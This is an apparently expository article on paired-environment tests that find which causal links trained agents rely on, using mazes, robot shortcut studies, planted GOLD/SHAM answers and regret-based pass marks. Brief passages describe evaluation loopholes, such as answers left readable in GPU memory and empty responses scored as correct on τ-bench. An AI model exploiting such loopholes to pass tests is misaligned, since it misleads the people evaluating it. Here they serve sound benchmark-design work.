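# Testing causal understanding in learned agents with paired environments

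## Why success in one environment does not show what an agent responds to

A paired-environment test is a way to find out which features of its surroundings a trained agent responds to. The tester runs the same agent in two environments that differ in one cause-effect link, specified in advance, and compares what the agent does and achieves in each. The method is used in research on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, and it follows the logic of a controlled experiment. Testers need it because an agent can succeed for the wrong reason, and as long as the wrong reason and the right one occur together, they can't tell from its successes which one explains them.

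### The grass-and-sand maze

*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind, 2020) contains a small example of the problem. An agent starts at the foot of a T-shaped grid maze with a reward pill at the end of one arm. The episode ends when the agent reaches the end of either arm. The floor is grass or sand. Agent A trained only in mazes where the pill was on the left if the floor was sand and on the right if it was grass. Agent B trained in all four combinations of floor and pill position, so during its training the floor carried no information about where the pill was. Both agents had the same network design and learning algorithm.

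In the mazes that A trained on, the two agents look equally competent. When the pill is on the left, each goes left with an estimated probability of 0.996. So the experimenters broke the link between floor and pill. They put the agent in one of the two familiar mazes and decided at random whether to move the pill to the other arm. They also set the floor at random and recorded which way the agent turned. The table gives the estimates that Déletang and colleagues reported.

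| Condition | Choice | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pill seen on the left | left | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Pill seen on the right | right | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| Experimenters put the pill on the left | left | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| Experimenters put the pill on the right | right | 0.473 | 0.996 |
| Experimenters lay grass | left | 0.996 | 0.515 |
| Experimenters lay sand | right | 0.987 | 0.497 |

Moving the pill from the right arm to the left raises the probability that A goes left from 0.527 to 0.536, less than one percentage point. The same move raises B's probability by 99 points. Changing the floor shifts A's probability by 98 points and B's by about one. A therefore follows the floor while B follows the pill, a difference nobody could have seen by watching them in A's training mazes.

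The figures are posterior estimates from 1,000 rollouts (complete simulated episodes), so they differ slightly from raw success rates. Déletang and colleagues started from a flat prior, which treats every possible probability as equally likely, and updated it on the counts. An agent that succeeds in all 250 episodes therefore gets an estimate of 251/252, or 0.996, which is probably why that number recurs. The researchers acknowledge that they gave no confidence intervals. The gaps are wide enough that this hardly matters for these two agents. But the experiment had only one agent per training scheme, so it cannot show how often A's kind of training would produce an agent like A.

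The text and the table also seem inconsistent about which floor went with which side. According to the text, A trained on grass with the pill on the right, but in the table A turns left on grass almost every time. Swapping the labels would fix this, and the conclusion holds either way.

The limit of the experiment that matters more for later practice is that moving the pill showed something was wrong with A, but not what A was following instead. The experimenters suspected the floor because they could see it in such a bare maze, and they warn that this kind of inspection will not generally work in richer environments.

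### The maze as a set of equations

An *agent* is a trained system that receives observations and chooses actions, and its *policy* is its rule for choosing them. The *reward* is the number that the environment returns, and training adjusts the policy to collect more of it.

A *structural causal model* is a set of variables, each computed by its own equation from its direct causes and random noise. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, use such models to describe the environments in which agents learn. They separate the background variables, which come from outside the model with some probability distribution, from the variables that the equations determine. Each equation is a *mechanism*: it states how one variable is produced from its direct causes. For the maze, with an arrow meaning "is computed from", the mechanisms are:

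- C ← a fair coin toss
- F ← C (the floor)
- R ← C (the side where the pill lies)
- T ← π(F, R) (the side that the agent chooses)
- Y ← 1 if T = R, otherwise 0 (the reward)

Let 0 stand for left and for the floor that accompanies a left-hand pill in training, and let 1 stand for right and the other floor. The model includes the agent's policy, π, as one mechanism among others. A's policy is very nearly T ← F, and B's is very nearly T ← R. In A's training mazes both F and R copy the coin, so F = R in every episode. Both policies therefore earn a reward of 1 every time, and more episodes of this kind would not distinguish them.

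An *intervention* sets a variable or replaces a mechanism from outside and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. Moving the pill at random replaces R ← C with R ← C′, where C′ is a second, independent coin toss. The floor and pill now match only half the time, so A's expected reward falls to ½ while B's stays at 1, which is close to what the table shows.

A's rule is a *shortcut*, meaning that it earns reward in training through a feature that merely accompanies the real cause. The floor predicted the pill perfectly in A's mazes, so a policy that relies on the floor scores as highly in training as any policy can.

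### Observing and intervening

Two variables are enough to show the difference between watching a variable and setting it. In another simulation by Déletang and colleagues, a blue agent and a red agent stand in a corridor and step left or right at the same time. One leads, choosing its direction at random. The other tries to match the leader but acts at random a tenth of the time. The analyst does not know which agent leads.

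If the analyst sees red step left, blue has very probably stepped left too, whichever of them leads. Inferring this from the pattern in the record alone is called conditioning, and the probability is written P(B = left | R = left). Now suppose the analyst pushes red to the left. If red leads, blue still follows. If blue leads, the push does not affect blue's step, so the chance that blue goes left is one half, far lower than when the analyst only sees red step left. The probability after a push is written P(B = left | do(R = left)), a notation that goes back to the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

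No amount of watching reveals the leader, because any joint distribution of two variables factors both ways:

P(B, R) = P(B) P(R | B) = P(R) P(B | R).

The first product describes a world in which blue leads and the second a world in which red leads, but both give every observation the same probability. An analyst who starts with even odds on the two hypotheses therefore stays at 0.5 after watching. When the experimenters forced red to the left just once, the probability that blue was the leader rose to 0.823 if blue went right and fell to 0.361 if blue went left. The first shift is larger because a follower rarely breaks away from its leader, so blue going right is strong evidence that blue leads. Blue going left is weaker evidence because a leader or a follower could easily do the same.

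Observation can also lead to a wrong conclusion. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a clinic with two treatments, X = 0 and X = 1, where the patient's age U (scaled to run evenly from 0 to 1) affects both the prescription and the recovery Y. Physicians give treatment 1 to everyone with U below 0.8 and treatment 0 to the oldest fifth. A patient recovers if U is below 0.4 − ΔX, where 0 < Δ < 0.4. Treatment 0 is better because it cures everyone treatment 1 would cure and some others.

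In the clinic's records with Δ = 0.1, nobody on treatment 0 recovers, because all of those patients are too old to recover on either treatment. Of the patients on treatment 1, 0.3/0.8 = 37.5 percent recover. An agent that learned from these records would prescribe treatment 1. But if treatments are assigned regardless of age, treatment 0 is better, with 40 percent recovering on it and 30 percent on treatment 1. Age, like the coin toss in the maze, is a common cause that makes two variables correlate without either producing the other.

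### Two different causal questions

Research on causes in reinforcement learning often asks what causes what in the environment, as Volodin, Wichers and Nixon (2020) do in *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions*. In their example, someone who has always lived near a rooster that crows before every sunrise might predict the sunrise from the crowing, and would discover the mistake after moving away, since the sun still rises. The researchers' method fits a causal graph to data from an agent's episodes, rewards the agent for actions that would expose a false link in the graph, and then refits the graph on the new data. They measure success by how well the graph matches the environment, regardless of the agent's score.

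A different question, and the one tested in the maze, is which features of the environment cause the agent's choices. The experimenters had built the maze, so they already knew that the floor does not affect where the pill is, but they did not know whether A's left turn depended on the floor or on the pill.

The experiment does not support saying that A "thinks" the floor causes the reward. A may represent nothing about causes, and may ignore the pill only because its training never penalised it for doing so. A paired-environment test takes the environment's causal structure as known, at least for the link under test, and uses that knowledge to find out what the agent responds to.

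### The same failure in larger systems

Experiments with the same structure as the two-floor grid maze give similar results on modern agents. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language-action models, which are robot controllers built on networks pretrained on images and text. These models are supposed to follow a written instruction. By the paper's definition, a shortcut can form when an irrelevant visual cue is statistically linked to the instruction in training. A shortcut policy uses the cue in place of the instruction, whereas the intended policy chooses its action from the instruction and the relevant parts of the scene.

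In one simulated task, the robot had to place a cube on a mat to its left or to its right. Every demonstration of the left-hand task had a brown background, and every demonstration of the right-hand task had a white one. The experimenters then swapped the backgrounds, so that each instruction appeared with the background of the other task. Four of the five models trained on these demonstrations succeeded in 90 to 97 percent of attempts with the original pairings. With the swapped pairings, those four never succeeded and always attempted the task that matched the background.

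The fifth model, SmolVLA, fell from 98 percent success to 5 percent, but it never attempted the task that matched the background. Crossing the cues had lowered its performance in some other way. A tester who recorded only success would have concluded that all five models used the same shortcut.

Suspicious correlations in the training data can help a tester decide where to look, but the tester still has to run the agent. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) attributes such shortcuts to too little variety within each collection of demonstrations and large differences between collections. That is surely part of the explanation, but Gerigk and colleagues trained different models on identical demonstrations and found that they relied on the cue to very different degrees. The same happened on a physical robot. Cup colour and a towel in the background were both correlated with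 the instruction in training. When the experimenters mismatched the cues and the instruction, one model followed the cues in every trial and another in 27.5 percent of trials (with one training run for each).

An agent can also learn to act for a wrong reason while its score barely changes. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language-model agents that could call a web search or run Python code. The training set held 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems, and in one version every factual question carried an irrelevant tag that resembled a label from a web index. On GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems, adding the tag raised the rate of search calls from 0.9 percent to 40.1 percent, while accuracy fell only from 84.4 percent to 83.0 percent. In an agent trained on the same questions without the tag, adding it raised search calls by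 only 1.4 percentage points, so the habit came from training with the tag. Someone checking only the final answers would have missed it, because an agent can run a pointless search, ignore the results and still answer correctly.

### What a paired-environment test is

These experiments share a design that a paired-environment test makes explicit. The tester names one cause-effect link, the *declared dependency*, and changes it in a copy of the original environment, leaving every other mechanism alone. The original is the *base environment*, and the copy is the *altered environment*. The tester runs the same trained agent in both and checks whether its behavior and reward change with the dependency.

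In the maze, the declared dependency could be the link from the coin toss to the pill. The base environment has R ← C. An altered environment might have R ← 1 − C, which puts the pill in the arm opposite the one the floor used to indicate. By the equations above, A would behave the same way on each floor as before and its reward would fall from 1 to 0, while B would turn the other way on each floor and keep its reward. The gap is this large because the alteration changes only the link on which the two policies disagree.

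Many tests in unfamiliar environments are less targeted than paired comparisons. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) describes seven altered environments for checking what a learned environment model has picked up. Six change the arena's layout, for instance by enlarging it, but keep its dynamics. The seventh keeps the arena and changes how a cue relates to the dynamics. A failure in an enlarged arena could have many causes, including the unfamiliar layout itself, whereas changing the cue tests one particular dependency. Some testbeds, such as the robot simulator CausalWorld, let the tester set individual variables directly, which makes such narrow changes easier to build.

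### Three meanings of causal understanding

Researchers use "causal understanding" for at least three abilities, and a result that supports one of them may have no bearing on another.

- **Acting correctly when a cause changes:** the agent's choices stay right after someone alters a cause that matters to the reward.
- **Learning a new cause:** the agent can work out a cause-effect link that it did not know before, from observation or from its own experiments.
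- **Holding an internal causal model:** the agent contains a representation of what causes what, from which it could derive the effects of actions.

Agent B acts correctly when the pill moves, but it had trained on all four combinations of floor and pill, so the experiment did not test whether it could discover anything. *CausaLab* (2026) comes closer to a test of learning. In its environment, hidden equations govern the properties of imaginary crystals. The agent gets some past measurements and a limited number of interventions on one crystal, and must then predict a withheld property of a second crystal that obeys the same equations. It cannot succeed by copying a value it has already seen, because the two crystals have different properties. *Grounding Before Generalizing* (2026) reports a related experiment, in which language models received the solutions to one puzzle of levers and a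 door and then faced a new puzzle with the same causal structure. The experiment measured how many attempts the earlier solutions saved.

It is harder to tell whether an agent has an internal model. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) proposes that a system tracks a property causally only if it represents, perhaps implicitly, how that property depends on interventions, P(p | do(X = x)), and not only the correlation P(p | X = x). Good behaviour alone does not obviously meet this standard. B could collect every pill with the rule "go to where the pill is", which does not explain why pills are where they are. More generally, *Causality in the human niche* (2025) gives model-free reinforcement learning as an example of adaptive behaviour that needs no explicit internal model. In this kind of learning, an agent learns which actions lead to reward without learning to predict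 its environment.

But *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) presents a theorem that any agent that can solve a decision task robustly must have learned a causal model of the process that generates its data, however it was trained. The theorem concerns agents that cope with a large set of changes to their environment, whereas B has coped with one kind of change in one maze. A paired-environment test directly measures whether an agent acts correctly when a particular cause changes. It can also measure learning if the tester lets the agent gather experience in the altered environment. Inferring what the agent represents internally from either result requires further argument, and researchers dispute how much that argument can establish.

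## Building two environments that differ in one dependency

A tester can attribute a difference in an agent's results to the declared dependency only if nothing else differs between the two environments. This is achievable in a simulator, where the tester can read and edit every equation, but mistakes are easy to make because a single edit can have unintended effects.

### The construction procedure

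Take an invented room in which the agent can pull a lever. Pulling it opens a door and lights a lamp, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for getting through the door before time runs out. With L for the lever, D for the door and M for the lamp, the mechanisms are D ← L and M ← L, plus the reward rule. To build a pair from such a room, the tester would:

1. Write the environment as a structural causal model, listing each variable, its equation, its noise, what the agent observes and how the environment computes the reward.
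2. Name the link that will change, before running any agent.
3. Copy the environment and, in the copy, replace the mechanism that the link leads into.
4. Keep every other mechanism, the noise, the observations and the reward rule.
5. Check the copy against the original.

If the environment runs for many time steps, each variable has one copy per step, and the new mechanism has to apply at every step.

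In *Constraint-based difference graph discovery in a linear setting*, Bystrova and Devijver (2026) write the replacement as a pair (Xᵢ, f̃ᵢ), where Xᵢ is the variable whose mechanism changes and f̃ᵢ is its new mechanism. They assume that the other equations stay the same, a property known as modularity. In a simulator, modularity depends on how the code is written. If the door and the lamp use the same line of code, editing that line to change the door also changes the lamp.

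Keeping the noise means that episode 17 in the altered environment uses the same random draws as episode 17 in the base environment. *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) does something similar in a simulator where language-model agents run experiments to find the direct causes of an outcome. The simulator draws each individual's noise values once and reuses them whenever the agent observes or experiments on that individual. Setting the same random seed in both environments may not keep the noise the same, because if the new mechanism draws one extra random number, every later draw in the episode shifts. It is safer to give each mechanism its own stream of random numbers.

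The reward rule matters at least as much. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026) re-tested a published planning model that moves a point through a two-room world. With the same weights, planner and fifty episodes, changing only how the test constructed the goal cut the success rate from 84 percent to 8 percent. If the goal changes along with the declared dependency, a tester could easily mistake a similar drop for a failure of causal understanding.

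### Five kinds of change

The table gives a small example of each change a tester might make. N stands for a coin toss and B for a button in the room.

| Change | Base environment | Altered environment |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a link | Pulling the lever opens the door: D ← L | A coin toss decides whether the door opens: D ← N |
| Adding a link | D ← L, and the button does nothing | The door needs the lever and the button: D ← L and B |
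| Reversing a link | Turning wheel 1 also turns wheel 2 | Turning wheel 2 also turns wheel 1 |
| Changing strength or form | One pull opens the door | Three pulls open the door |
| Breaking a correlation | The lamp lights when the agent pulls the lever: M ← L | A coin toss decides whether the lamp lights: M ← N |

The same two environments can test how an agent responds to an added link or a removed one, depending on which environment it trained in, but these are different tests. If the button becomes necessary, the agent has to start using something it had learned to ignore, whereas an agent that keeps pressing the button after it stops being necessary loses only a little time.

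Reversing a link always changes two mechanisms, because wheel 2 has to stop following wheel 1 and wheel 1 has to start following wheel 2. A tester can still declare the reversal as one change, but if the agent fails, it could have failed on either half. Building two more pairs, one for each half, would show which half the agent failed on.

Breaking a correlation also removes a dependency from the equations, since the lever no longer affects the lamp, but it leaves the link that produces the reward unchanged. An agent that walks to the door whenever the lamp is lit will now often find the door shut, while an agent that walks there after pulling the lever does as well as before. This change is the right one when the tester suspects a particular shortcut.

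Some published environments change far more than one link at a time. *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (2025) describes the Chemical environment, in which ten objects each have one of five colours and recolouring one object also changes the objects that depend on it. In one setting, the root object's colour determines whether the links form a fully connected graph or a chain. The full graph has 45 links and the chain has 9, so switching from the graph to the chain removes 36. This suits testing whether agents can learn changing structures, but a tester could not trace a failure to any one link.

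### Changing a value

Changing a variable's value is a weaker intervention than changing how variables depend on each other. Suppose the tester in the grass-and-sand maze fixes the coin toss at C = 1 in every episode. The pill is now always on the right, with its usual floor. Both links from the coin still hold, so agent A, which follows the floor, and agent B, which follows the pill, both collect every pill. The tester can learn which feature each agent uses from the edit R ← 1 − C, but not from this change.

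*Causal Effect Identification in Heterogeneous Environments from Higher-Order Moments* (2025) defines do(X = x) as replacing X's whole equation with the constant x, which removes any links from X's causes. The coin has no causes within the model, so fixing it removes no links. *CausaLab* uses an intervention that shifts a variable's value while its causes continue to act on it.

Bystrova and Devijver call an intervention hard if it forces a variable to take a value and cuts every incoming link, and soft if it changes the variable's mechanism but may keep some or all of its inputs. Most edits in a paired test are soft, because the tester wants to change one input to a mechanism and keep the rest.

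### Recording what changed

A *difference graph* has the same variables as the two environments and an arrow from X to Y wherever the direct effect of X on Y differs between them. A missing arrow means that the direct effect is the same in both environments or absent from both. Ideally, the graph for a paired test has one arrow.

*Causal reasoning in difference graphs* (Assaad, 2024) defines these graphs on the equations rather than on causal diagrams, because many changes alter a coefficient and leave every arrow in place. A door that needs three pulls has the same causal diagram as a door that needs one. Assaad also allows a link to point in opposite directions in the two environments. Obesity often leads to type 2 diabetes in the general population, but among people taking certain antipsychotic drugs the onset of diabetes can lead to weight gain. The difference graph then has arrows in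 both directions, which form a cycle, although neither population's diagram contains one. Bystrova and Devijver exclude this case by assuming that both environments share one causal ordering.

It is tempting to find the changed links by comparing correlations, but this can give the wrong answer. Bystrova and Devijver consider Y = aX + bZ + ε, where X and Z are independent and only b changes between environments. The difference graph should have a single arrow, from Z to Y. Yet the correlation between X and Y is

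ρ = a√Var(X) / √(a²Var(X) + b²Var(Z) + Var(ε)),

which depends on b. With a = 1 and all three variances equal to 1, raising b from 1 to 3 lowers the correlation between X and Y from 0.58 to 0.30, even though X affects Y exactly as before.

Difference graphs are harder to interpret when effects are not additive, because adding one link can change the effect of another. In the room where the door needs both the lever and the button, the added button link stops the lever from opening the door by itself. Assaad restricts the analysis of direct effects to linear models partly because a direct effect in a nonlinear model can depend on the values of other variables. A tester working with rules like "lever and button" should probably record the old and new equations next to the graph.

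The selection diagram, an older notation, can show differences that difference graphs can miss. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) defines it as having an extra arrow into any variable whose equation or noise distribution differs between two models. The arrow doesn't show which input changed, but it would mark a lamp that had started to flicker more often for reasons unrelated to the lever.

### Checking for a second change

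The tester can check whether an edit has changed another mechanism by recording a sequence of actions, replaying it in both environments with the same noise, and comparing the full state after every step. Any variable that the declared dependency does not influence, directly or through others, should match exactly. For example, if the edit concerns the door, the lamp should light at the same steps in both rooms.

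Comparing the two environments only works if replay is exact, so the tester should first run the base environment twice with the same seed and actions and check that the runs match. *NetForge RL* (2026), a simulator for training agents to defend computer networks, derives all its randomness from one seed, along with the timestamps in its logs, which would otherwise come from the real clock. Its automated tests compare runs with a stored reference trajectory and check a hash of everything the agent can observe.

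*Reinforcement Learning for the Game of Balatro* (2026) first checked its simulator of the card game by manually copying each move into the real game and looking for differences. It found this laborious and error-prone, and later automated the step-by-step comparison. *MobileGym* (2026), a simulated phone for testing agents that operate apps, stores the environment's whole state in a structured file and reports any change outside the task's expected outcome. A tester could compare the two environments in a pair the same way, treating the consequences of the declared dependency as the expected differences.

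Variables downstream of the edit need another approach, because they may legitimately differ between environments. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (Patel, 2026) shows that if a variable's equation and noise are the same in every environment, its distribution given its direct causes is also the same, even when the causes themselves behave differently. The tester can therefore check whether the variable responds to its causes in the same way in both environments, though only for values of the causes that occur in both. Statistical tests of this kind can raise many false alarms. In Patel's experiments, two natural designs rejected true invariance 49.3 and 100 percent of the time, instead of the intended 5 percent. Someone with access to the code can avoid this problem by giving both versions of the equation identical inputs and comparing the outputs.

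Average reward is a poor substitute for these checks. *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment-Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which researchers planted faults in reinforcement-learning programs. Comparing average rewards missed some of the faults because training is random. Checks for missing or out-of-range numbers would also miss a value that was only out of date or rounded.

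### Appearance and giveaways

An edit can change how the environment looks in ways that a person may not notice but that matter a great deal to a neural network. For debugging, Singh used a 32-pixel version of the two-room world that looked almost identical to the real one, but its images were 25 times farther from the training images than the training images were from each other. Planning in it did worse than random for three training runs, although a simple readout of the network's internal state still located the agent almost perfectly. A tester who had redrawn the altered environment this way would have recorded a total failure unrelated to the agent's causal understanding.

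Under replay, the images and text the agent receives should be identical up to the step where the declared dependency first makes a difference. If the altered room needs a button, the base room should have one too, even though it does nothing there.

The same comparison can expose a giveaway, such as a level name or timestamp that reveals which world the agent is in. Unless the tester has chosen to tell the agent which world it is in, a simple classifier given only the observations before that step should do no better than chance at telling the worlds apart. Leftover data is harder to spot. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding benchmark that left correct answers in the graphics processor's memory, where submitted programs could read them. The paper recommends clearing all state between tasks and isolating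 the agent from the answers.

### Difficulty

An edit can also make the task harder or impossible. If a coin toss decides whether the door opens, even a perfect agent gets through only half the time, so a fall in reward from 1 to ½ would not be evidence about what the agent had learned.

Running a few scripted policies in both environments exposes the cruder problems. These policies might do nothing, act at random, or always pull the lever. Zhu and colleagues found that on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, an agent that returned empty responses succeeded on 38 percent of the airline tasks, compared with 35 percent for an agent based on the language model GPT-4o. Some of those tasks were deliberately impossible, and the scoring counted an empty response as a correct refusal.

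The scripts should cover each way of solving the task, because an edit may affect only some of them. In a simulated catapult game described in *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026), one successful solution bounced a projectile off a black ball into a basket, while another sent it straight in. Removing the black ball made the first solution fail but had no effect on the second. Shrinking the ball that sets off the catapult made only the second fail. A tester who averaged the results of the two solutions would have misjudged each object's effect.

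A better measure of difficulty is the score of an informed solver, a program that tries to do as well as possible using a sound method or knowledge of the environment's rules. That score can also serve as a standard for the agent. Liu and colleagues built such a solver for their experiments on finding direct causes. Without knowing the true graph, it starts with observations, then runs a controlled experiment on each candidate and applies a standard significance test. At the default budget it found exactly the right causes in 299 of 300 trials, but with a fifth of that budget it did so in 60. An agent that failed on the smaller budget might therefore have reasoned well but run out of data.

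The solver should do about equally well in both environments in a pair. If it does not, the tester can adjust the altered environment until it does, or make that environment easier than the original, so that added difficulty cannot explain a failure.

### Control pairs

Even with a perfectly built pair, the agent might have reacted the same way to any change. A *control pair* tests for this by differing only in something that should not affect the right behaviour, such as the colour of the lamp. If an agent fails as badly in the room with a blue lamp as in the room with a changed door, we can infer little about its understanding of the door from its failure in the second room.

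Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, use a careful version of this idea to test whether language-model agents answer questions from the evidence they are supposed to use. Each agent can search a small collection of documents, and each question appears in three conditions:

- CLEAN contains only the documents that the benchmark authorises.
- GOLD adds a sentence to one document that states the correct answer.
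- SHAM adds the same sentence to the same document, with a wrong answer of a similar type and length.

The question, model, search interface and scoring are the same in every condition. Asked who wrote the screenplay of Alain Resnais's second film, one model answered wrongly in CLEAN, correctly in GOLD, and with the planted wrong name in SHAM.

The difference GOLD − CLEAN estimates how much the score rises when the correct answer becomes available. But adding any sentence might change an agent's behaviour, whatever the sentence says. GOLD − SHAM controls for this by comparing two sentences that differ only in the answer they give. The main experiment covered 135 questions, each asked through four interfaces.

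| Model | CLEAN | GOLD | SHAM | GOLD − CLEAN (points) | GOLD − SHAM (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.0% | 70.9% | 45.0% | 18.0 | 25.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.0% | 83.9% | 60.0% | 16.9 | 23.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0% | 83.3% | 64.3% | 11.3 | 19.1 |

All six differences have confidence intervals that exclude zero, so the scores depended on the planted answer. The planted answers also hid a difference between models. The larger Qwen model beat the smaller one by 5.0 points in CLEAN but scored 0.6 points lower in GOLD, a gap too small to show that the order had reversed.

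GOLD − SHAM combines the help from a correct answer with the harm from a wrong one. For Llama, about 18 of the 26 points come from GOLD scoring above CLEAN and 8 from SHAM scoring below it. Those 8 points may also include the effect of adding any sentence, whether or not it contains a false answer. The averages also can't establish that the planted sentence caused the agent's success on a particular question. The sample favours short answers because the researchers could not write a suitable sentence for every question.

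In a variant with 38 questions, the planted sentence gave the answer in a different form from the one the scorer expected, such as "Peachtree St." instead of "Peachtree Street". The larger Qwen model scored 10.5 points lower in GOLD than in CLEAN. Luo and Peng treat this as a limit of the measurement, since the edit could unintentionally make an agent lose credit for repeating a correct answer in the wrong form.

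Another variant split the answer between two documents, so that neither was enough alone. GOLD still beat SHAM by 11.8 points for Llama and 14.6 for the larger Qwen. In the main experiment, a detector had worked well by searching each agent's logs for a single document that covered both the question and the answer, but it failed here. Reading an agent's logs therefore cannot reliably replace changing what it sees.

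The study varies the information available to the agent, not any physical mechanism. Resnais's film has the same screenwriter in all three conditions. To apply the design to the lever room, a tester could build a third room in which the button controls a second lamp instead of the door. An agent that responds to what opens the door should change its behaviour when the door needs the button, but not when the lamp needs it.

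Agents can react strongly to changes that ought not to matter. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) gave shopping agents the same requests and products in two versions of each of nine simulated online marketplaces. One version added features that favoured certain products, such as sponsored placement and fees that appeared late. The best product for the user was the same in both versions, but the agents bought it 78.6 percent of the time without these features and 17.3 percent of the time with them. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the marketplace's incentives alone, which seems slightly too strong, because hidden fees and buried listings also make the best product harder to find. Running an informed solver with the same step limit could show how much harder.

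### Names that carry no prior knowledge

Language-model agents bring knowledge from their training text into every environment. If a text-based room has a "lever" and a "door", the model can guess, before trying anything, that the lever opens the door. The guess is right in the base environment and wrong in an altered one where the lever does nothing. The tester therefore could not distinguish a model that relied on the names from one that had learned a shortcut in the base environment.

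Liu and colleagues avoid this by labelling variables with random strings, so that an agent cannot use the names to recall what usually causes what. Other experiments suggest this precaution is worthwhile. *Improving constraint-based discovery with robust propagation and reliable LLM priors* (2025) tested several methods that use language models to recover causal graphs, replacing the real variable names with unrelated names of animals, colours or atoms. On Asia, a well-known test graph, MosaCD's score fell from 0.93 to 0.67, where 1 means it found every link and added no false ones. In *Variable names provide priors* (2026), language models predicted numbers from five examples. Removing the variable names raised their error by 8.84 percentage points on average, and shuffling the correct names among the variables raised it by 5.51.

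Results like these do not show whether the models were using general knowledge or recalling a famous benchmark. *When Should Semantic Priors Enter Partially-Identified Causal Discovery?* (2026) finds a similar advantage for meaningful names and states that familiarity with the benchmark could still contribute. Renaming the variables may not remove that familiarity. In an audit reported in *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* (2026), the language model Claude judged several well-known graphs, including Asia, easy to identify even from obfuscated names, and it matched their disguised names to the originals. It is safer to generate new graphs as well as new names, as Liu and colleagues do, and to use the same names in both environments in a pair.

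## Predicting what different agents would do in each environment

Before running an agent in a finished pair of environments, the tester should write down what each plausible kind of agent would do in both. It is too easy to find an interpretation that fits the results after seeing them. Suppose an agent's reward falls when a switch stops opening a door. One tester could conclude that the agent had understood what the switch did, since its success depended on the switch. Another could conclude from the same drop that the agent had understood nothing, since it failed to adjust.

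Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) give similar advice for tests of language models in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. They ask dataset builders to release small sets of closely related examples with each dataset, so that the builders can state beforehand what would convince them that a model has the intended ability. Sets built later are still useful, but the failings of existing models may bias them.

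Resani and Shi (2026) followed a stricter procedure in some of their *Do-JEPA* experiments on world models, which are networks that predict the results of actions. They fixed their hypotheses, thresholds and random seeds in a protocol file before collecting the data or before opening the test sets with altered conditions, then ran those tests once, on the final model.

### A constructed example

In this invented example, an agent can use a switch that opens a door to a reward of 1 or take a long route that always yields 0.6, but it doesn't have time for both. A visible sign beside the switch reads "connected" in the base room and "disconnected" in the altered room, where the switch does nothing.

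The *reference policy* is the best policy for someone who knows the environment's causal structure and sees what the agent sees. Here it uses the switch if the sign reads "connected" and takes the long route if the sign reads "disconnected". The other three policies in the table ignore the sign. The *paired difference* is the result in the base environment minus the result in the altered one. *Regret* is the reference policy's expected reward minus the agent's expected reward in the same environment.

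| Policy | Reward, base | Reward, altered | Paired difference | Regret, base | Regret, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Always use the switch | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Always take the long route | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Choose at random | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The agent that always uses the switch shows the largest difference in reward between the two environments, even though it doesn't detect that the link was cut. Cutting the link changes what the switch does, regardless of what the agent knows about it. The agent that always takes the long route doesn't detect the cut either, and its reward is the same in both environments.

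An agent can match the reference policy's paired difference while ignoring the sign. If it uses the switch with probability p in both rooms, it earns 0.6 + 0.4p in the base room and 0.6 − 0.6p in the altered one, so its paired difference is p. At p = 0.4, the difference is 0.4, the same as the reference policy's.

### Regret in both rooms

Regret distinguishes these policies because it compares the agent's performance with the best achievable performance in each room. Only the reference policy has zero regret in both rooms. Always using the switch gives zero regret in the base room and 0.6 in the altered one, while always taking the long route gives 0.4 in the base room and zero in the altered one.

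Since an agent's reward is the reference policy's reward minus the agent's regret, its paired difference is

reference policy's difference + regret in the altered room − regret in the base room.

The agent that uses the switch 40 percent of the time has a regret of 0.24 in both rooms, but it looks good on the paired difference because equal regrets cancel.

The tester can use the same arithmetic to set a pass mark. An agent that ignores the sign has a regret of 0.4(1 − p) in the base room and 0.6p in the altered one. Changing p to lower one raises the other, and the two are equal at 0.24 when p is 0.4, so any policy that ignores the sign has a regret of at least 0.24 in at least one room. A tester could announce in advance that an agent passes only if its regret is below 0.1 in both rooms. That threshold allows for a few clumsy episodes and still fails any agent that ignores the sign.

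How well the pair works depends on the rewards. If the long route paid 0.95, an agent that always took it would have a regret of only 0.05 in the base room and none in the altered one, and the tester would struggle to tell it from a slightly imperfect reference policy. For a long route worth v, the best policy that ignores the sign has a regret of v(1 − v) in both rooms, which peaks at 0.25 when v = 0.5. A long route worth 0.6 is therefore close to the best choice.

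### Choosing changes on which the rivals disagree

Déletang and colleagues describe the general rule behind this choice, which is to propose several causal explanations of the same behaviour and then choose a manipulation that makes some results more probable under one explanation than another.

They applied the rule to a question about memory. In their maze, a patch of grass or sand at the start of a wide corridor indicates which end holds the reward, and the agent can see only one tile around itself. An agent with an internal memory and an agent without one both chose the correct end at least 97 percent of the time. The agent without a memory could have done this by walking along a different wall for each cue, so that its position recorded the cue.

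The researchers therefore pushed each agent to the opposite wall partway along the corridor. An agent that remembered the cue should cross back, and one that relied on its position should continue to the wrong end. After the push, the agent with a memory reached the correct end with an estimated probability of 0.996 for either cue. The other agent's probability was 0.107 on grass and 0.004 on sand.

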